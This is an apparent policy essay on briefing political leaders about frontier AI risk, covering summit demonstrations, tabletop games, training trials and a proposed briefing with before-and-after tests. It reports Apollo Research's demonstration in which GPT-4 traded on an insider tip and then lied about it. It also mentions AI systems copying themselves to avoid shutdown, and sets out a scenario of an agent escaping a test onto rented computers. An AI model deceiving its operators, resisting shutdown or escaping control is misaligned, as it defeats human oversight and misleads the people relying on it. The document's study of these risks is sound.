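Two days before the Bletchley summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British government team that became the AI Safety Institute, announced that it would show delegates 10-minute demonstrations of the four kinds of risk on the agenda. It hoped to raise awareness of the risks and of "the need for coordinated action". The demonstrations were therefore meant to draw attention to the risks and also to persuade delegates of a policy view.

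In the best-documented demonstration, GPT-4 played a trader at a made-up investment firm. Employees told the model that the firm was struggling, gave it a secret tip about a merger, and warned it that trading on such a tip was illegal. The model agreed that it shouldn't use the tip. After another message about the firm's troubles, it bought the shares anyway, then denied using inside information when asked. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that the model did this consistently.

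Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told the BBC in *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* that his team had to search for a scenario in which the model behaved deceptively. In most situations it wouldn't, and he called the deception "more of an accident" than a plot. He also thought the result had hardly surprised OpenAI. The model can lie nearly every time in one scenario and rarely in others, so a delegate who heard only about the first would badly overestimate how often it lies, and could easily conclude that chatbots plot against their owners. Neither account records whether the presenters at Bletchley gave the audience Hobbhahn's caveats, which would have taken about a minute.

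Most heads of government probably missed the demonstrations, which were on the first day, because the leaders' sessions were on the second. Nobody appears to have tested what those who watched learned from them.

Letting people use a system themselves may teach them more about where it fails. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes a study of chat logs from about 1,500 judges who had an AI assistant called JudgeGPT. Judges with hands-on training used it more for editing and summarising, which language models do fairly reliably, and less for broad legal questions, where the models are more likely to make things up. They may have just done what the trainer recommended, but that is still using what they learned. A prime minister could spend her ten minutes trying to make a model fail at something she knows well. She would see that a system can do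 one task impressively and fail badly at the next, though she wouldn't learn much about losing control of AI.

### Playing the other government

A tabletop exercise is a role-played scenario in which participants make decisions as events unfold. The best-documented one on frontier AI is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or between four and five hours each.

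Players typically form four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses two policies in its own words and divides its research effort among kinds of AI. Each team must commit before it knows what the others have done, and it can keep its choices secret. The facilitator then works out what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

When a team was about to release the most advanced AI in the game, the facilitator nearly always offered to let it wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever accepted. Many of these players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety, and teams playing companies had often spent the game telling governments how seriously they took safety. Leaders can learn from a lecture that competition makes people cut corners, but those who have just done it themselves may be quicker to ask what would make a real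 company keep its promise to pause.

However, players may be learning the designers' assumptions. The reflections came from three facilitators who had all helped create the game and write the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also decided how the players' improvised policies turned out. A team playing a government could win by accumulating power, which makes a race more likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They also state that one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is not a neutral exercise.

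The facilitators report that players arrive fairly confident about how AI will develop and come to appreciate how uncertain it is. If so, the game improves their judgement. It would be easy to check whether players' forecast ranges widen by asking for them before and after the game. A separate evaluation of the players was still forthcoming when the paper came out.

Politicians may also react differently from the people who have played so far. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know a lot about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups such as university courses, think tanks, student societies and AI companies, and the paper has no category for governments. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI or AI policy or were training to.

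In 2025, Pakistan's National School of Public Policy ran an exercise for officials on the use of AI in ministries. *Simulation Exercise NMC 123* describes how the school divided course participants into five groups that August, each representing a ministry such as energy or education. About a week later, they presented comparisons of a traditional ministry with one that uses AI. The exercise probably helped them think about their own jobs, but it didn't require anyone to decide what to do about a dangerous model.

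Heads of government might do better with a simpler format that Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game. The host describes a situation, asks the participants what they would do, and then asks them why. A game takes one to two hours. The participants' choices usually don't affect what happens next, so the host doesn't have to invent consequences and has less influence over what the participants learn.

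### A course with essays and exams

The strongest evidence that training can change how officials use evidence comes from Pakistan. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) studied about 200 recruits to an elite branch of the civil service. The paper calls them deputy ministers, but they had just passed an entrance exam with about 15,000 candidates.

In October 2020 each recruit chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to measuring cause and effect, and a self-help book called *Mindsight*. A lottery then decided which book they got, with better odds for the one they had chosen, so the researchers could compare people who had wanted the same book but received different ones. Everyone wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising the book and one applying it to their job. In March 2021 each group attended an online session with presentations,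 a half-hour lecture by one of the book's authors and a half-hour discussion.

The recruits who had studied cause and effect later scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's regular exams on research methods and public policy, so the average trained recruit would beat roughly 70% to 80% of the others. The researchers hadn't set these exams, so the scores are better evidence of knowledge than the recruits' own statements about how much they valued data.

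The researchers also asked recruits to choose between deworming schoolchildren and building school computer labs, and deliberately recommended the labs. They then showed everyone a short summary of a trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. Among trained recruits, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. Only those who had expected a smaller effect switched, as the rule for belief updating predicts. Untrained recruits did not shift towards deworming, and some moved their estimates in the wrong direction.

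The effect seems to have lasted into the officials' jobs. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023), a set of conference slides, reports that a year after the course, trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by randomised trials, and recommended three times as much money. Few other studies of briefings have measured use, the highest of the four levels.

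However, the same course might make a leader worse at thinking about AI risk. It taught recruits to value randomised trials highly, and afterwards they would pay only half as much for data that showed a correlation. Nobody can run a randomised trial of losing control of AI, so the evidence consists of incidents, laboratory tests and arguments, and a leader who had just taken this course might dismiss all of it. Even the deworming result does not clearly show good judgement, because researchers have argued for years about how much deworming helps and the recruits saw only a few lines about one study. A course on AI risk would have to teach people to weigh weak evidence.

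The recruits also had an unusual reason to do the homework, which included writing 3,000 words on a book about statistics. The workshop counted for 5% of their graduation requirements, and their academy results affected their later postings. No one can require a president to do this kind of homework.

### Courses that push in one direction

The same researchers have tested courses on AI itself. *AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned senior Pakistani officials to AI workshops. The workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and affected how much funding they allocated to digital projects. The researchers also randomly assigned officials to what they called "AI fairness activism", which made them less willing to adopt AI and reduced that funding.

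*Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), an earlier plan for a trial, proposed teaching 100 officials about the benefits of AI, 100 about its dangers and 100 nothing. The trial would have directly tested what happens when a host presents only the benefits or only the dangers.

Both workshops may have taught true things, but officials moved toward what the material favored, and a change in a budget doesn't show that anyone understood AI better. Training can even affect values. *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) found that teaching junior ministers why empathy is useful made them at least 0.4 standard deviations more altruistic. This may be good in a civil servant, but a host who claims only to inform leaders should worry about changing their values by accident.

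Elected politicians might respond differently from civil servants. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* is a registered trial that randomly assigns elected officials to training in using evidence or to placebo sessions at the same times. Its results should be a better guide to what a summit could do than studies of civil servants.

American congressional staff can take a much shorter course, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI*, which lasted three days in 2026. It brings House and Senate aides to California for talks by academics, technology executives and campaigners. According to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers*, 24 aides attended in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. The 2024 group included 13 aides from each party.

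Stanford HAI (2023) wrote that the camp helped aides "think critically" about AI. That may well be true, but it is the organiser's opinion, and aides who apply to spend three days on AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. If more people apply than there are places, Stanford could draw lots among the qualified applicants and give all of them, whether or not they attended, the same test that autumn. This would cost very little and would be the first proper trial of an AI course for people who write American laws.

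### Technical fellows

Putting a technically trained person in a politician's office requires almost no effort from the politician. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, usually for a year, and newer programmes do the same with AI specialists. A fellow can write questions for a hearing, spot a mistake in a bill, and explain a news story on the day it breaks.

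The closest thing to a test of this is a trial by Crowley and colleagues, which matched researchers with randomly chosen congressional offices to work on child and family policy. Those offices came to value research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. The trial supports the idea that regular contact with a researcher changes an office's work. It doesn't show whether the member of Congress learned anything, and a member with an excellent fellow might reasonably rely on the fellow instead of learning about the issue herself.

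Governments struggle to hire such people. When Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June 2023, the department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. In its October report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because companies paid so much more. Outside funders can cover a fellow's salary, but they can also pick fellows who share their views about AI, so politicians should know who pays their fellows.

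Governments can also invite experts from other countries for a few days. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Jade Leung, a taskforce recruit who had led work on governing advanced AI at OpenAI, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders. It also reports that Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. The visit may have contributed to the centre's opening, but a government that invites someone like Leung is probably already considering such a centre.

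### Two experts who disagree

Organisers sometimes include opposing experts without letting leaders hear them disagree. Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan commented on the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. They hold very different views on AI risk, and their comments probably improved the paper. But a leader who read it got a single text and couldn't ask Narayanan where he thought Christiano was wrong.

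Experts who disagree about AI risk won't settle the matter in an hour's discussion in front of political leaders. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the risk over eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' stayed at about 0.1%. The discussions were more useful for identifying which future events would change each side's mind, such as independent testers finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A leader can remember two or three such events and watch for them.

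Pairing experts who disagree can also mislead leaders, because giving a lone dissenter half the time makes a nearly settled question look open. AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so hearing two speakers on that question is fair, but nobody serious disputes that a company can't switch off a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. The two experts should therefore agree beforehand on a list of facts and argue only about the rest. Leaders may also side with the more entertaining speaker, or with the one whose conclusion suits them, as Boris Johnson may have done when he heard from dissenting scientists in September 2020.

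### Eight times between summits

Even a very good briefing on AI goes out of date. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual summits. A leader who learned one February that AI could do a two-hour task would need to think about 16-hour tasks by the following February.

Estimates based on METR's data range from four to seven months, so the table gives the growth at both rates.

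| Time since the briefing | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 27 months (Bletchley to New Delhi) | 108 times | 14 times |

Both columns are based on a steady growth rate, and they measure the length of software tasks rather than how capable or dangerous AI is. The rate also depends on how the tests are run. Researchers at AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes how fast the most advanced AI appears to improve. A briefer should therefore present eightfold growth as the fast case and threefold as the slow one.

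Some of what a leader learns stays useful for longer. The idea of a time horizon, the reasons a model might resist its developers, and the difference between a forecast and a scenario should all hold up for years. A leader who understands them can update her view in ten minutes when given new numbers. Ballesteros (2025), in *Learning as infrastructure*, argues that states have to learn continuously to govern AI, and an annual summit isn't continuous. But repeated sessions help more if the first one taught concepts, because otherwise each later session only replaces one slogan with another.

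### A morning for 27 leaders

The plan proposed below is for a host who has 27 heads of government from 9:00 until 12:30, roughly as in Dublin. Nobody has tried all of its parts together.

Three weeks earlier, the leaders' sherpas spend two hours with both briefers. The sherpas question a draft of the briefing paper, try a version of the exercise, and warn the organisers about anything their leaders are likely to misunderstand. They can also answer their leaders' questions on the flight home, when the briefers are no longer there.

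The paper is two pages long. The first page lists facts that both briefers accept. On the second, each briefer gives a probability for the same event by the same date. For example (with invented numbers), one might think it "unlikely (15%)" that by the end of 2030 an AI system will keep running for a month against its developer's wishes, while the other thinks it "very unlikely (0.5%)". The second page also shows the spread of answers from a survey of researchers, so that readers don't mistake the two briefers' views for the full range, and lists what would change each briefer's mind.

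The morning begins with a ten-minute anonymous test. The briefers then have half an hour, and each must first explain the other's argument in terms the other accepts. Leaders then question them for 50 minutes, without prepared statements. If each of the 27 leaders read even a three-minute statement, that would take 81 minutes, more than a third of the morning.

After a 15-minute break, the leaders form three groups of nine for a 75-minute decision game. In the game, a company reports that an AI agent has escaped from a test and may be running on rented computers in four countries. The company's testers estimate a 30% chance that it can spread further. Each leader writes down whether to order data centres to disconnect the affected customers, which include a hospital booking service. The group then discusses the question and decides. Next, one group learns that the alarm was probably false,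 another learns that the agent has already spread, and the third learns nothing new. Each group decides again, and all 27 leaders spend 20 minutes comparing their decisions. Because the groups receive different news, the exercise doesn't teach everyone that alarms are always right. In the last ten minutes, the leaders take a second test.

Three months later, the same briefers hold a 45-minute video call, share one page showing which numbers have changed, correct anything they got wrong, and repeat the test.

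| Element | Support | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing sherpas | Cases | Eisenhower's science adviser could pass on corrected estimates because he worked with the officials who needed them |
| Two pages with numerical probabilities | Trials | Members of the public understood phrases such as "very likely" better with the number beside them |
| Two briefers who differ | Reasoning | The Pakistani workshops show the danger of a one-sided course, but nobody has tested a two-sided one on leaders |
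| Exercise ending in a decision | Cases | The Intelligence Rising facilitators' accounts, mostly of games with people who already knew about AI |
| Follow-up after three months | Cases | Thatcher learned about the climate through repeated contact with Crispin Tickell |
| Test before and after | Reasoning | Trials show that taking tests helps students remember, but heads of government may react differently |

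Even that row's evidence is weaker than it looks, because the trials behind the paper tested single features on other kinds of people. A trial in Pakistan gives the follow-up a little support too. The course's effect on how highly recruits rated quantitative evidence grew from about 1 point to 1.5 on a five-point scale after the March session, though the researchers measured this that same day.

### Reading the test results

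Five of the test's eight questions have factual answers. The other three require judgement, such as deciding which of four observations would count most against one briefer's view. The leaders also state how worried they are and how likely they think the event in the paper is, but these answers don't count towards the score.

Measuring knowledge, worry and risk estimates separately lets the host tell whether a briefing informed, alarmed or persuaded the leaders. If their knowledge scores rise and their worry stays the same, they learned something, but if only their worry rises, the briefing frightened them. If scores stay flat while nearly everyone's estimate moves towards the same briefer's, that briefer was probably just more convincing.

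Testing the same people twice also makes better use of a small group. Because every leader serves as her own comparison, the smallest average improvement that the test could reliably detect is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2(1 − r)/n)

standard deviations, where n is the number of leaders and r is the correlation between their two scores. With 27 leaders and a correlation of 0.7, that is about 0.42, compared with 0.76 when half of 28 leaders go unbriefed.

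This design is precise, but it has no unbriefed group for comparison. The news hardly changes between 9:00 and 12:30, so it can't explain much of an improvement that morning, but leaders might do better because they have already seen similar questions. The host could reduce this problem by writing two versions of the test, equal in difficulty, and giving half the leaders version A first and the other half version B. By the three-month test, leaders will have read a lot of news, so it would be much harder to attribute a higher score to the briefing.

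### Time, tests and staff

The plan takes a lot of time from busy leaders, but Thatcher gave a whole day to climate change, and the EU's leaders gave a morning to AI. Sherpas and briefers do most of the extra work. If a war or a budget crisis cuts the session to an hour, the host should keep the paper and the two briefers, and let the sherpas do the exercise without their leaders. The host should also keep the follow-up, because 45 minutes three months later may be more useful than another 45 minutes on the day.

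The test is harder to defend. Newspapers would be eager to report that most of Europe's leaders had failed an exam on AI, and every leader in the room would know it. The organisers could use paper forms with random codes, publish nothing about individuals or countries, and destroy the forms after the three-month test. Some leaders would still refuse, and they might be the ones who know least, in which case the average score would overstate what the group knows. As a fallback, the organisers could ask the questions in an anonymous keypad vote, as conference speakers often do. They couldn't then compare each leader's answers over time, but the briefers would still see what the leaders had misunderstood while there was time to explain it again. Testing the sherpas would be easier still, though it would only measure what the sherpas know.

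The most serious objection to training leaders is that they need only good staff. Prime ministers approve nuclear power stations without knowing reactor physics, and this is generally accepted. The evidence also favours training staff, because the participants in the best trial of a course were officials, and Crowley and colleagues ran their trial with offices. A government that has to choose between training its leader and training her advisers should probably start with the advisers.

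But staff can't do everything for a leader. When her advisers disagree, she has to choose between them, and without some knowledge of her own she'll tend to pick the one she likes or the one who agrees with her. She may have to negotiate with another leader over lunch, as Kosygin did at Glassboro, with no time to ask an expert whether the other side's claim is true. In an emergency like the one in the exercise, she might have an hour to weigh a 30% chance of something very bad against the certain disruption of shutting down a hospital's bookings. Advisers can explain where the 30% came from, but voters elected her to decide how much risk the country should accept.
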